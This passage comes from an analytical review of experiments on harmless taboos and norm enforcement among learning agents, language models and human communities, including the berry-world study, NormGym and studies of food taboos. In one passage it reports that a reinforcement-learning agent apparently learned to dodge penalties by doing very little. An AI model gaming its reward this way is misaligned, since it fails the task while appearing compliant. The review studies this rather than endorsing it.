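This inflation of the default benefit is probably small. Picking the best of three equally good, independent windows would have added about 0.3 standard deviations by luck (own arithmetic), much less than the gaps of at least 1.5 to 2.0 between the best and worst settings.

A more serious problem is that the benefit may come at a different time in another setting. In the default world, it was significant for only about three tenths of training. With 16 types of berry, a larger share of the berries is taboo, so agents probably get more practice at punishing and learn it sooner. The harmless taboo could have helped them a great deal but stopped helping before the measurement window began. With 28 types, its main benefit could have come after the window ended. In either case, the measured benefit would be smaller than in the default world even if the taboo was equally useful over all of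 training. Comparing total return over all of training, or the number of steps a population needs to reach a given return, would have been better.

### Other things that changed with the settings

The harmless taboo's benefit may have tended to increase with group size partly because collective return adds up the rewards of all the agents. Köster and colleagues do not mention dividing it by the number of agents. If the taboo earned every agent an extra 20 points, collective return would rise by 120 points in a group of six and 200 in a group of ten, even though each agent gained the same amount. This can't explain why the benefit peaked in groups of eight.

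The researchers describe the world as more densely populated with more players, so crowding also varied with the number of agents. Enlarging the world in proportion would show which of the two matters. Crowding might not make a second taboo more useful, because agents in a crowded world also get more practice with one taboo and so might have less need of another, though this is an inference.

Adding berry types makes credit assignment harder, but it also reduces how much food agents give up by obeying the harmless taboo. The taboo rules out one in 15 safe types when there are 16 types in total, and one in 27 when there are 28. The harmless taboo may also provide relatively more practice at punishing when there are many types. In the earlier example, where stray shots hit each agent once every 12 berries, it raises the number of marked agents by 40% with 16 types and by 54% with 28 (own arithmetic).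 Both effects would make the harmless taboo more beneficial with more berry types, even if the poison were no harder to trace.

Varying the delay is the cleanest of the three variations, because it leaves the taboos, the marks and the payoffs for punishing unchanged, and it also gave the strongest result. But a longer delay makes the poison less important as well as harder to trace. For an agent that eats at random, the discounted harm from its first pink berry falls from about 14 points with a delay of 50 steps to about 5 with a delay of 150, barely more than the 4 points it earns by eating the berry (own arithmetic).

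There is also reason to expect the effect to jump as the delay grows instead of rising steadily. Agents learn from sequences of 100 steps. With a delay of 50 steps, eating a pink berry and being poisoned by it fall in the same sequence about half the time. With 75 steps, they do so about a quarter of the time, and with 100 or more, never. These figures are our own arithmetic and assume that sequences are cut at random points. Agents without a taboo already learned nothing about the poison at 100 steps, so a longer delay could hardly make them do worse. On this reasoning, the harmless taboo should help less at 50 and 75 steps and about equally at the other three delays. The no-rules condition would show whether agents can manage without a taboo at the shorter delays, but Köster and colleagues report it only for the default world.

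### What happened to these runs in later versions

In the conference abstract's one sentence on the variations, Köster and colleagues say that the benefit is larger with large groups, more types of berry and a longer delay, but they leave out the caveat that the relationships are not monotonic. Someone who reads only the abstract would probably think the benefit rises steadily, which the preprint doesn't support.

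Köster and colleagues had dropped the variations by the April 2021 version, which describes only the default world, with eight agents, 24 types of berry and a delay of 100 steps. The main text of the PNAS paper doesn't report the variations either. Köster and colleagues published the learning curves shown in the paper's plots, but these presumably don't cover the altered worlds, so outsiders can't use those data to try another time window.

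They give no reason for dropping the runs. They may have lacked space, since the tests of single agents were new in 2021, or doubted the results. Either way, the evidence that the benefit varies with the environment is much weaker than the evidence that it exists in the default world.

### Settings they did not vary

Every population had either no harmless taboo or one, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a second would add to the benefit or cancel it.

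Köster and colleagues also kept the payoffs for punishing fixed, so that an agent gains points on average only if it punishes the right target more than 57% of the time. If firing took away 5 points instead of 20, the threshold would be 14%, and agents could do well by shooting almost anyone. At 30 points it would be 86% (own arithmetic), and beginners might give up before they became accurate enough. Practice should matter most between these extremes, where agents can gain from punishing but only if they become skilled at it. The default of 20 points may happen to be a favourable value in that range.

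Food was always plentiful. If berries were scarce, agents would lose more by passing up a harmless one, which should reduce the benefit of the taboo. But they would also miss fewer berries while chasing offenders, so they might be more willing to punish. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

The marks were always correct, but even a low error rate could change the results considerably. If only the pink berry were taboo and each of the other 23 types marked the eater by mistake 5% of the time, an agent that eats at random would receive 1.15 false marks for every correct one. The errors would therefore produce slightly more extra offenders than a harmless taboo does (own arithmetic, ignoring agents that are already marked). Punishers would get the same practice at chasing and aiming, but foragers would find it harder to learn which berry to avoid, because punishment could follow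 any meal.

The researchers used the same learning algorithm, discount factor and sequence length throughout. A run with sequences of 200 steps would be especially informative, because eating the pink berry and the start of the poisoning would then often fall in the same sequence. If agents in that run learned to avoid the poison by themselves, the benefit of both taboos would depend on sequence length, a technical setting unrelated to norms.

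The total population was also 12 in the runs they describe. In the PNAS paper, they say this is too small to reflect human societies accurately. They assume the results would carry over to larger populations but leave testing this to future work.

### If every berry were taboo

More taboos can't always be better, though the practice explanation might seem to imply that they are. The extreme case, in which all 24 types are taboo, shows why. Nobody has run this version, so what follows is inferred from the payoffs.

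If every berry were taboo, offenders would be everywhere, because any agent that had eaten since its last punishment would be marked. But the only way to comply would be to eat nothing. Agents can't die of hunger, so one that complied would just earn no points from food. The taboos would also stop protecting agents from the poison, since eating a pink berry would be no more likely to lead to punishment than eating any other.

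If the eight agents ignored the taboos and each ate 100 berries at random, each would eat about 66 of them while poisoned, as in the earlier example, and the group would earn around 1,600 points from food. Each correct punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, so about 80 would reduce it to zero. That is ten per agent, or one per agent every 100 steps (own arithmetic). Skilled punishers could easily punish more often than that, which would make the group's total negative.

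An individual agent would have good reason to stop eating. To make up for one 35-point punishment, a healthy agent must eat about nine berries and a poisoned one 35, which takes about 90 or 350 steps at one berry every ten steps (own arithmetic). An agent whose neighbours usually punish it sooner than that scores higher by eating nothing.

But universal compliance probably wouldn't last. If nobody ate, nobody would be marked, and a shooter would lose 20 points for every shot that hit someone. Agents would learn to stop firing, and eating would become worthwhile again. The population might alternate between eating and abstaining, or settle at an intermediate level of punishment. In either case, it would do worse than a group with no taboos, which would suffer just as much from the poison but lose nothing to punishment once its agents had stopped shooting one another.

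The practice would also be worse. The table below shows what happens early in training as the number of taboos rises, assuming the same illustrative rate of stray hits as before.

| Taboo types | Share of time an agent is marked | Average gain from hitting a random agent | Types left to eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | −8.3 | 23 |
| 2 | 50% | −2.5 | 22 |
| 3 | 60% | +1.0 | 21 |
| 6 | 75% | +6.3 | 18 |
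| 12 | 86% | +10.0 | 12 |
| 24 | 92% | +12.3 | 0 |

(Own arithmetic, assuming that agents eat at random.)

The first harmless taboo increases the share of marked agents by 17 percentage points, and the next adds only 10. With three or more taboos, an agent in this example gains on average by hitting whoever is nearest, so it has less reason to learn to distinguish marked agents from unmarked ones. If agents responded by shooting more, they would clear more marks, and random shots would become less rewarding again. The turning point therefore depends on the hit rate, but the benefit of adding harmless taboos could start to shrink after only one or two. Researchers could find where it peaks by running two, five and 11 harmless taboos and measuring return over the whole of training.

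## Agents that must work out the rules for themselves

In the berry world, a visible mark shows agents whom to punish. Without it, they would have to infer what counts as an offence from their neighbours' behaviour. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues built agents that do this in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021). They call the berry study's labels "hand-crafted", and two of them, Köster and Leibo, had also worked on that study.

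### A classifier and a motive to punish

These agents also punish with a beam. When one agent has another in range, it can fire, which counts as disapproval, or hold its fire, which counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of each of these occasions, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest thinking of this public record as gossip. The agents don't share their rewards or network weights.

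Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a second neural network. The classifier takes a single frame, as a potential punisher would see it, and outputs a score Ψ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the group disapproves of what is in view. Training reduces

loss = −(mean of log Ψ when the agent fired) − (mean of log(1 − Ψ) when it held its fire)

The agents also have a built-in motive to punish as the group does. An agent that fires when Ψ is at least 0.5 gains a bonus α, and one that fires when Ψ is lower loses β. In the first of two games, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, while a berry is worth 1 or 2 points. This motive is much weaker than the one in the berry world, where punishing a marked agent earns a net reward worth nearly four berries (this report's calculation).

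A slight tendency to punish something can grow into a norm. The loss gives its two means equal weight however rare punishment is, so Ψ exceeds 0.5 for anything the group punishes more often than average. Suppose agents fire on 2% of occasions overall, but on 3% when the neighbour is grey. A well-trained classifier would give grey neighbours a score of about 0.6 (own arithmetic). Firing at them would then earn the bonus, so agents would do it more often. Vinitsky and colleagues observed this kind of bandwagon effect, but the link to the weighting is an inference from their training procedure.

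### Some groups settled on a berry nobody prefers

In the first game, 16 agents live among 384 sites that grow red, green or blue berries. Agents can replant a site in another colour, and each colour grows faster the more sites it has. A field of one colour produces berries three times as fast as an evenly mixed one (own arithmetic from the growth rule). But planting takes time away from eating, and half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. The second game is similar. It has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow well only if agents concentrate on cleaning up one kind.

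An agent's colour shows what it has done recently. For example, planting red turns the agent red, and eating can turn it grey. Unlike the mark in the berry world, the colour doesn't show whether the group disapproves, but the agents still depend on it because a classifier that looks at a single frame can't learn a norm about acts that leave no visible trace.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the first game 20 times and the second 10 times, and compared their agents with ordinary learners without a classifier. With the classifier, the leading berry colour came to cover more than half the sites on average, and collective return rose in both games. The researchers show the returns as learning curves but do not give a number for the gain.

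In the first game, the classifier made agents punish free-riding and planting a rival colour more, relative to planting the leading colour. The total number of hits stayed about the same in that game and rose in the second, so the groups' higher earnings did not come from punishing less.

The norms that emerged were not always the best available. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish those who plant nothing, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue. Assuming all agents eat equally, a blue field brings in a third fewer points than a red or green one but more than twice as many as an evenly mixed one (own arithmetic), so a blue norm can still be better than none. One group fell back into complete free-riding.

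The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution game, return rose early and then quickly fell. This may be because once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier gets no new examples of it and loses the ability to recognise it, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause. In another variation, agents learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves. They did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents with the public record.

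Vinitsky and colleagues did not test the effect of adding a harmless rule. A preference for blue is arbitrary, but it replaces a better norm instead of adding to one. Their agents would suit such a test well, because they would need separate examples of each offence that looks different. The test would therefore avoid an objection to the berry world, where breaking either taboo leaves the same mark and punishers have only a single task to learn.

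### Language models as newcomers

More recently, researchers have used harmless rules to test large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Invented rules with no purpose are useful for this because they are unlikely to appear in a model's training text.

*NormGym* has 50 such norms. They govern where agents may go, how and when they may move, how they queue, and who may use a shared resource. One forbids leaving by the left door, another allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and a third requires a zigzag queue. The newcomer gets 10 points for each of two goals, such as reaching a counter and then leaving, and loses 20 points each time it breaks the norm.

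After 200 steps in a café, the newcomer takes its final belief about the norm into six new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a library. The designers arranged these episodes so that an agent taking the shortest route would always break the norm.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models, reaching both goals without a violation in 55.3% of the café episodes (83 of 150, own arithmetic) and 51.3% of the episodes set elsewhere. In the café, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%, while none of the four smaller models scored above 3.3%. When the designers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it.

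The designers also trained conventional reinforcement learning agents for a million steps on each norm. The better of two versions succeeded in only 12.7% of café episodes. The other reached all its goals when violations and collisions carried no penalty, but only 10.7% of them when they did, which suggests that it had learned to avoid penalties by doing very little.

For comparison, the designers recruited 50 people, each of whom tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The human score of 88.0% uses the best performance on each norm, because the designers wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a success rate of 41% would be enough for at least one of four people to succeed 88% of the time (own arithmetic). We therefore can't conclude from these figures that a typical person does better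 than Opus 5.

The models learned far more from their own sanctions than from other agents'. Their stated beliefs about the norm improved most after the models broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another social group. Over the next 56 steps it saw 173 such moves go unsanctioned, but it revised the belief only after receiving a penalty itself. Most of the human participants, by contrast, reported relying on watching others or on both kinds of evidence.

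The design of the models' memory may explain part of this difference, though this is an inference. The memory flagged steps on which the model itself received a sanction and kept up to five of the older flagged steps, but it had no similar flag for sanctions on others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the accuracy of all the models' beliefs, including its own. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these scores, but they had seen its reasons for the scores first.

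### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues tested newcomers in debates among three language models over difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of the models are residents that follow a hidden norm about how to write. They share their reasoning with the third, the newcomer, only if it follows the norm too, and otherwise reply "No response." The 48 norms include using a star symbol, ending with a farewell, and writing "drendal" instead of "and".

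Newcomers that had only a memory of the last ten debates largely failed to learn the norms, even when they used a powerful model, Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a separate component to edit the newcomer's messages. Some versions first tried to state the norm, but the most successful one rewrote each message to resemble the residents' messages without stating the norm, and followed it about 61% of the time.

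Results varied widely between norms. The newcomers included a required check mark 79% of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time. A newcomer with a low score may still have worked out the norm but miscounted.

Wynn and colleagues also gave the residents personal habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied these along with the norm, and those that followed the norm more reliably also copied more habits. In one case, the norm required a particular symbol, but the newcomer described it as also requiring a second symbol and two words that were only residents' habits. Components that paid attention to sanctions copied habits somewhat less.

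The researchers limited newcomers to 200 words and gave the residents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, to make copying a burden. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, by more than half with the strongest model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the newcomers kept copying. This is plausible, but the word limit could also have hurt accuracy directly by leaving less room for reasoning (this is an inference).

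The experiments had no human participants, so the researchers compare the models with children in published studies, who are more selective about what they copy.

The results are somewhat more encouraging in *NormGym*, which took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the residents an irrelevant habit. The model still followed six of the eight perfectly. However, it had already mastered these norms, and a visible cross identified every offender. Also, 43% of the rules in Opus 5's final beliefs were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it.

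One inference is that this sort of copying could help pointless customs spread among language models, though a habit becomes a norm only if someone punishes those who drop it.

### Groups that made rules but left punishment to others

Language models may be slow to set up such punishment themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) placed groups of six agents, all using the same model, in three games where they gathered resources on a grid, contributed to a shared pool, or traded. In 30 runs, ten per game, the agents began with no rules and could propose and vote on rules every ten turns. None of the 30 groups adopted a rule that members should give something up to punish one another.

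Niranjani and colleagues go further and write that no group ever proposed such a rule, but they counted only adopted rules. The evidence is also weaker than the total of 30 runs suggests, because only the shared-pool game had a dedicated punishment action, which let an agent spend one token to take three from another. No group adopted such a rule in that game's ten runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 26% (own arithmetic, upper 95% limit).

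The tally shows that 29 of the 30 groups adopted an administrative penalty, although the researchers' text puts it at "roughly half". A typical rule reduced the share of anyone who contributed too little. The groups left enforcement to an overseer or to the system, but nothing in the simulation carried out the penalties. The researchers suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. If the tally is correct, it seems more likely that the agents were willing to have penalties but did not think of administering them themselves.

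For comparison, Niranjani and colleagues used an automated search to find rules that would give groups a high score. In the shared-pool game, it produced a rule that agents should spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less than the maximum of ten. Groups with the search's rules scored 0.472, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own, on a scale with a practical maximum of about 0.6.

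The researchers attribute much of this advantage to punishment, but their detailed results show that agents spent no tokens on it in any of these runs. The threat of punishment may have helped, though a simpler explanation is that another rule from the search required every agent to contribute ten tokens each round.

This matters for the practice explanation because a group of language models that leaves punishment to an imaginary authority would get no practice at punishing, however many harmless rules it had (an inference). The berry agents, by contrast, earned a reward for correct punishment.

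### What nobody has tested yet

None of these four studies tests whether adding a harmless rule helps agents learn to enforce an important one. In *NormGym* and in Wynn and colleagues' debates, enforcement is in place from the start and the newcomer can't punish anyone, so the results concern compliance. Niranjani and colleagues studied which rules agents choose. Vinitsky and colleagues studied how enforcement develops, but not whether adding a harmless rule speeds it up.

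One training experiment in *NormGym* comes a little closer. It trained a small model to choose permissible actions, to judge whether another agent's action broke the norm, or to do both, then tested it on norms it had not seen in training. The model succeeded in 2.0% of episodes after training on actions alone, in none after training on judgement alone, and in 13.7% after training on both.

This might mean that learning to recognise offences helps an agent comply with norms. But the percentages correspond to one and seven successes in 51 episodes, and chance could produce that difference (p ≈ 0.06, calculated for this report, treating the episodes as independent). The model also only had to judge offences, not punish them.

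A direct test could let newcomers in *NormGym* sanction other agents. Every community would have one useful norm, and half would also have a harmless one. Researchers would measure how soon the newcomers correctly sanctioned violations of the useful norm. The two norms would involve different behaviour, so any benefit from the harmless one would have to come from something more general than extra examples of violations of the useful norm.

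None of the four studies repeats the berry experiment's comparison between one taboo and two, so none counts as a replication. The review of related work in *NormGym* cites the berry study as evidence that silly rules can support enforcement, but mentions no replication. That review is not a systematic search, so it could have missed one.

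## What the experiments cannot show about human institutions

Köster and colleagues suggest that silly rules in human societies may partly serve to train people to enforce and obey the rules that matter. They also warn that higher rewards in a simulation are not by themselves evidence that silly rules evolved for this purpose. The researchers gave their agents the taboos and a reward for enforcing them. People have to come up with their own taboos and reasons to punish, and the habit of punishing has to last from one generation to the next.

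### Where the rules come from

Köster and colleagues decided which berries were taboo in order to study how agents learn to enforce and obey a rule separately from how the rule arises. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of a harmless taboo, but it does not explain why a group would have one.

Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols studied one way such a rule could arise in *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025). They told participants about an imaginary island with two groups of creatures, the Hibbles and the Glerks. In one of five scenarios, the text said that purple berries are unsafe for Glerks to eat because they are poisonous to them, but it didn't mention any rule. Participants imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote down what they would tell their child about the island. The next group read one of these messages, picked at random, instead of the original text, and then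 wrote their own. Each scenario ran for four generations of about 90 people.

Over the generations, fewer messages gave reasons, and more participants simply told the child not to eat the purple berries, without mentioning the poison. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants' average agreement that the act was forbidden rose from 3.48 among those who had read only the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

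Partington and colleagues conclude that repeated teaching can turn advice into a prohibition, but the change was fairly modest. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so readers of the original text were already undecided about whether the act was forbidden, and the fourth generation leaned only slightly towards expecting punishment.

In a second study, more relevant to silly rules, the text said only that Glerks don't like eating purple berries because they think the berries are icky. Later generations again came to see eating them as forbidden. Average agreement that it was unsafe also rose, from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62 in the fourth, although the original text never mentioned any danger.

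Partington and colleagues also tried a text in which the berries were unsafe for Hibbles, while participants still wrote as Glerk parents. In their responses, a sensible precaution for Hibbles became a pointless restriction on Glerks. The share of participants who told Glerks not to eat the berries, and gave no reason, rose from 9% in the first generation to 44% in the fourth.

Some real taboos may have similar origins. *Food taboos*, a review of the subject, suggests that people could have seen someone have an allergic reaction to a food such as shrimp, then avoided the food and finally banned it. Such a ban would presumably do nothing for people without the allergy.

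These results help explain how a group could end up with harmless taboos that nobody designed. They also make the abundance of silly rules weaker evidence for the practice account. If people drop the reasons when they pass on advice, a society could accumulate many pointless rules whether or not the rules help anyone (this is an inference). The rules might also last without being useful. When Partington and colleagues began a chain with the bare statement that Glerks are not allowed to eat purple berries, agreement that it was forbidden still averaged 4.93 after four generations.

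All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, and none of them could try a berry or punish anyone. In a real group, a hungry person might well eat the berry and discover that it is harmless. The experiments measured whether people expect punishment, not whether they would carry it out.

### Why anyone would punish

Köster and colleagues describe the reward their agents receive for punishing as "hefty" and acknowledge that they have not shown that punishment would evolve. In 2014, Hadfield and Weingast criticised theories of law that assume people prefer to follow legal rules, because these theories don't explain how the preference emerges. One can infer that a built-in reward for punishing has a similar limitation, since it doesn't explain how the willingness to punish emerges.

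People do punish others even when it harms their own interests. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) note in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that people punish those who don't cooperate, even in one-off encounters. In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis explore the hypothesis that many people are predisposed to punish violations of norms that benefit the group, even when this leaves them worse off than other members. That hypothesis doesn't directly cover silly rules, because breaking one does the group no material harm.

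*Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) explains why a predisposition to punish is puzzling. A punisher gives something up, while everyone benefits from the deterrence. People who cooperate but leave the punishing to others, called second-order free riders, therefore do better than punishers. If people copy whoever is most successful, punishers should disappear. Punishing second-order free riders raises the same problem again, because people can leave that punishing to others too.

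Their proposed solution relies on conformity, the tendency to copy what most people do. In their model, people first choose whether to cooperate and can then punish each other in one or more rounds. Punishing someone takes φ points from the punisher and ρ points from the target. People who intend to cooperate or punish fail by mistake with probability e. The strength of conformity, α, runs from 0, where people copy only the successful, to 1, where they copy only the majority.

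Without punishment, conformity can maintain cooperation only if α is above 0.5. Henrich and Boyd consider this very unlikely, because beneficial new practices could then never spread. Punishment is much easier to maintain. When nearly everyone cooperates, punishers seldom have anyone to punish, so they lose little compared with free riders. With a single round of punishment, conformity keeps it going if, approximately,

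α > eφ/ρ

In the berry world, φ is 20 points and ρ is 35, so with an error rate of 1%, α only has to exceed about 0.006. If a silly rule doubled the error rate, the threshold would still be only about 0.011 (own arithmetic). Further rounds, in which people punish those who failed to punish, require even less conformity because they are needed less often.

This is a good explanation of how punishment could persist, but it assumes that nearly everyone already cooperates and punishes. In the berry world, the harmless taboo helps before that point, while agents still break the taboos often and punishers have to act often. Without the built-in reward, punishers would lose the most during this period, so weak conformity would probably not be enough to keep them punishing, though this is an inference.

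Köster and colleagues suggest that a slight tendency to punish what others punish could supply the missing reward, as it does for Vinitsky and colleagues' agents. They also conjecture that if agents became marked for failing to punish an offender they had seen, other agents would learn to punish them too. That seems likely as long as shooting a marked agent still earns a reward, but the marking wouldn't replace the reward. Without it, an agent would lose 20 points by punishing an offender. Punishing would be worthwhile only if failing to punish raised the agent's chance of being shot by more than 57 percentage points, and whoever shot it would also lose 20 points (own arithmetic).

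Their other conjectures begin with people who have something to gain from punishing. A victim might reward someone for helping them retaliate, or several people might act together to deter behaviour that hurts them all. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles modelled the second possibility in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. In their model, punishers signal that they are willing to punish, and do so only if enough others signal too.

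Both conjectures could explain why people punish thieves and freeloaders. They don't directly explain why anyone would punish a person for eating a harmless berry, or even a poisonous one, since neither act hurts anybody else. Presumably, people would first have to extend the habit of punishing to offences without a victim.

Köster and colleagues also point out that punishment can be as mild as a raised eyebrow, if it makes the offender feel ashamed. This would make the problem of who bears the burden of punishing much smaller, but it would also leave less to practise, because raising an eyebrow doesn't require chasing or aiming. We can infer that the easier it is to punish, the less a community should gain from extra offenders to practise on.

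### Whether the habit would spread

Even if silly rules benefit a group, individuals may do better by ignoring them. Someone who quietly eats the harmless food and never scolds others for eating it benefits from better enforcement without contributing to it. Köster and colleagues say a full evolutionary account would have to show that this individual advantage doesn't outweigh the benefit to the group.

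Their answer is that selection would act on the readiness to punish whatever the group forbids, rather than on each rule separately. An individual with this readiness enforces silly and important rules alike, so evolution wouldn't need to produce a separate taste for silly ones. On this view, the main question is why human groups enforce any rules at all, and the relevant comparison in the berry world is between the no-rules condition and the two with taboos.

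This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the main result less important to the explanation. If people punish whatever their group forbids, they will enforce silly rules whether or not the rules provide useful practice. One inference is that silly rules could be just a by-product of a general readiness to punish.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, considered people who punish offenders, punish those who fail to punish offenders, and so on. They found that this kind of punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that harms the group. Their examples of norms include wearing a tie, being kind to animals and eating the brains of dead relatives.

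The result is less surprising from an individual's point of view. Each person weighs what they give up by complying against the punishment they would otherwise face, without considering the effect on the group. In the earlier berry-world example, the expected punishment from skilled neighbours was about 28 points, enough to keep agents away from a berry seven times as rewarding as an ordinary one (own arithmetic). If the designers had made such a berry taboo, the agents could have learned to avoid it, at considerable loss to the group. Adding a harmless taboo might have helped them learn this sooner.

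Practice at punishing would strengthen bad rules as well as good ones. Practice with the harmless taboo raised collective return in the berry world because the designers had put the other taboo on poisonous berries. By inference, a community with a rule that bars some of its members from owning land might also get better at enforcing that rule.

Competition between groups could remove some harmful rules. Henrich and Boyd argue that once cooperation is stable in one group, it may spread through cultural group selection, in which the customs of more successful groups displace those of less successful ones. The berry populations never competed with each other, but Köster and colleagues propose adding an evolutionary algorithm with group selection in future work.

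The outcome of such a test could depend on when the groups compete. Populations with two taboos had a significantly higher return only in the middle of training, so selection at the end might not favour them. Human societies also never consist entirely of beginners, because children grow up among adults who already enforce rules. A silly rule might help each generation a little, or it might do hardly anything because the adults already punish well enough. Researchers could regularly replace an experienced agent with an untrained one and check whether the harmless taboo still helps.

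### Medieval Iceland had to decide who was guilty

Köster and colleagues take their comparison with medieval Iceland from Hadfield and Weingast's *Law without the State* (2013). That article uses Iceland, California during the gold rush, and medieval merchants in Europe and the Muslim Mediterranean to study how communities coordinate punishment by ordinary people. According to Kerekes and Williamson's *Discovering Law*, Iceland had an elaborate legal system but no coercive state from 930 to 1262.

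Berry agents gain at the expense of the offenders they punish, which might seem artificial without the comparison to Iceland, where people could take an outlaw's property. But Iceland's reward depended on a legal system that people had to create and maintain. It is also hard to see what property someone could take from a neighbour who had merely eaten the wrong food, unless the community treated this as a serious crime (this is an inference).

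Deciding who was guilty was much harder in Iceland than in the berry world, where the mark is immediate and always correct. Icelanders needed a jury to declare someone an outlaw, and jurors can disagree or make mistakes. The national assembly met for two weeks every June, so a person who committed an offence in July could wait most of a year for a judgment there, however skilled Icelanders were at catching outlaws.

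Swift and sure punishment in such a society depends on how well people judge cases. Silly rules might give jurors practice at that too, since they would have more cases to hear. But cases about trivial offences would take up time that the assembly could have spent on violence or theft. The berry world can't show which effect would be larger, because its agents have nothing to judge.

Berry agents are also equally powerful. They all have the same beam and lose the same amount by firing it, whoever they hit. None of them can change the rules, whereas in Iceland 39 chieftains sat on the council that reviewed and amended the laws. Punishing a chieftain was presumably riskier than punishing a poor farmer, who had fewer allies to take revenge. This suggests that where power is unequal, extra rules might mostly give people practice at punishing the weak.

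### Taboos that burden some people more than others

The taboos in the berry world apply to everyone. *Food taboos and animal conservation*, a systematic review, distinguishes general taboos, which restrict a whole ethnic group, from specific taboos, which apply during an illness or at a certain stage of life. Many specific taboos apply during pregnancy. Maggiulli, Rufo and colleagues (2022), in *Food taboos during pregnancy*, cite evidence that many pregnant women around the world eat less nutritious food because of cultural norms.

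*Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* describes such taboos among fishing households in Komodo District, Indonesia. Breastfeeding women are not supposed to eat parrotfish, rabbitfish, shellfish or sea urchins, because people say these foods upset the baby's stomach. Mothers also keep fish from infants and younger children. In the wet season, 32% of mothers ate fish when their child did not, compared with 17% in the dry season.

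An agent that obeys the harmless taboo gives up one of 24 equally nourishing kinds of berry, so it loses little. A mother who avoids several kinds of fish may lose much more, when she and her baby particularly need the nutrition.

Collective return can hide this kind of burden because it adds up everyone's rewards. Suppose a harmless taboo applied to only four of the eight agents in an episode, and the exempt agents did all the punishing. Suppose also that better enforcement of the poison taboo earned every agent an extra 25 points. If each restricted agent were punished twice for eating the harmless berry, it would lose 70 points and end up 45 points worse off. The exempt agents would each gain 30 points by punishing and end up 55 points better off. Collective return would rise by 40 points even though half the agents were worse off (own arithmetic, with illustrative figures).

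In this example, the exempt agents would also benefit from more restrictions on the others, at least while the others kept breaking them. People who make rules for a group they don't belong to may have a similar incentive. Studies that simulate human institutions should therefore report how gains and losses are distributed, as well as the total.

### Whether real food taboos protect health

The best-known evidence for useful food taboos comes from Fiji. Pacific Island Times' *Fiji’s traditional knowledge preceded science* describes a study that Joseph and Natalie Henrich published in 2010. They interviewed 60 adults in three villages about illnesses after eating certain foods. Pregnant and breastfeeding women in these villages avoid several kinds of seafood, and the taboos target the most toxic species. The study found that avoiding these species reduced a woman's chance of fish poisoning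 by 30% during pregnancy and by 60% while breastfeeding.

Like the taboo on the pink berry, these taboos protect people from a poison. The study is small and relies partly on people's memories of their illnesses, so the percentages are rough estimates. Its findings make it more plausible that a taboo can protect people from dangerous food, but the study doesn't test whether harmless taboos strengthen the protective ones.

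The Fijian women learned the taboos from their mothers, aunts, grandmothers and mothers-in-law, and from village elders known as "wise women". This looks more like teaching than punishment. Likewise, women in Komodo said that a woman who ate the wrong fish was disobeying her mother, but they considered it ultimately her own choice. If people follow food taboos mainly because relatives they trust advise them to, a community presumably has less need of skilled punishers and would benefit less from extra practice at punishing.

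Other food taboos have no known health benefit. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* examined which foods pregnant women in South Africa's Eastern Cape avoid. No one has established a link between the taboo foods and the harms the women feared. Some women nevertheless believed they had seen these harms. They blamed ringworm and weak immune systems in young children on foods the mothers had eaten while pregnant, such as fish, potatoes or peaches.

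The same women have a taboo on aloe juice, which the study describes as protective because drinking it during pregnancy may lead to abortion or premature delivery. The community therefore seems to have both a useful taboo and apparently harmless ones, much as in the silly-rule condition. Researchers could compare communities that share a protective taboo but differ in how many harmless ones they have. If the practice account applies to people, young women should learn the protective taboo sooner where there are more harmless ones. Researchers would need to account for other differences, because communities with many taboos may also be stricter or more traditional in other ways.

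### Whether people learn to enforce

The practice account also requires human enforcement to be a skill that improves with experience. On the nativist view, humans genetically inherit mental mechanisms specialised for acquiring norms, complying with them and wanting to punish those who don't. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes instead that people handle norms partly through general learning processes shared with many other species, and partly through ways of reasoning about norms that they learn from others during childhood.

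Children start enforcing norms early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet doesn't do something the way an adult did it, and six-year-olds will give something up to punish someone who divided resources unequally between other people. Nativists take this as evidence for an inherited mechanism, but six years is plenty of time for learning. Heyes offers her account as a framework for testing the two views against each other and doesn't claim to have settled the question.

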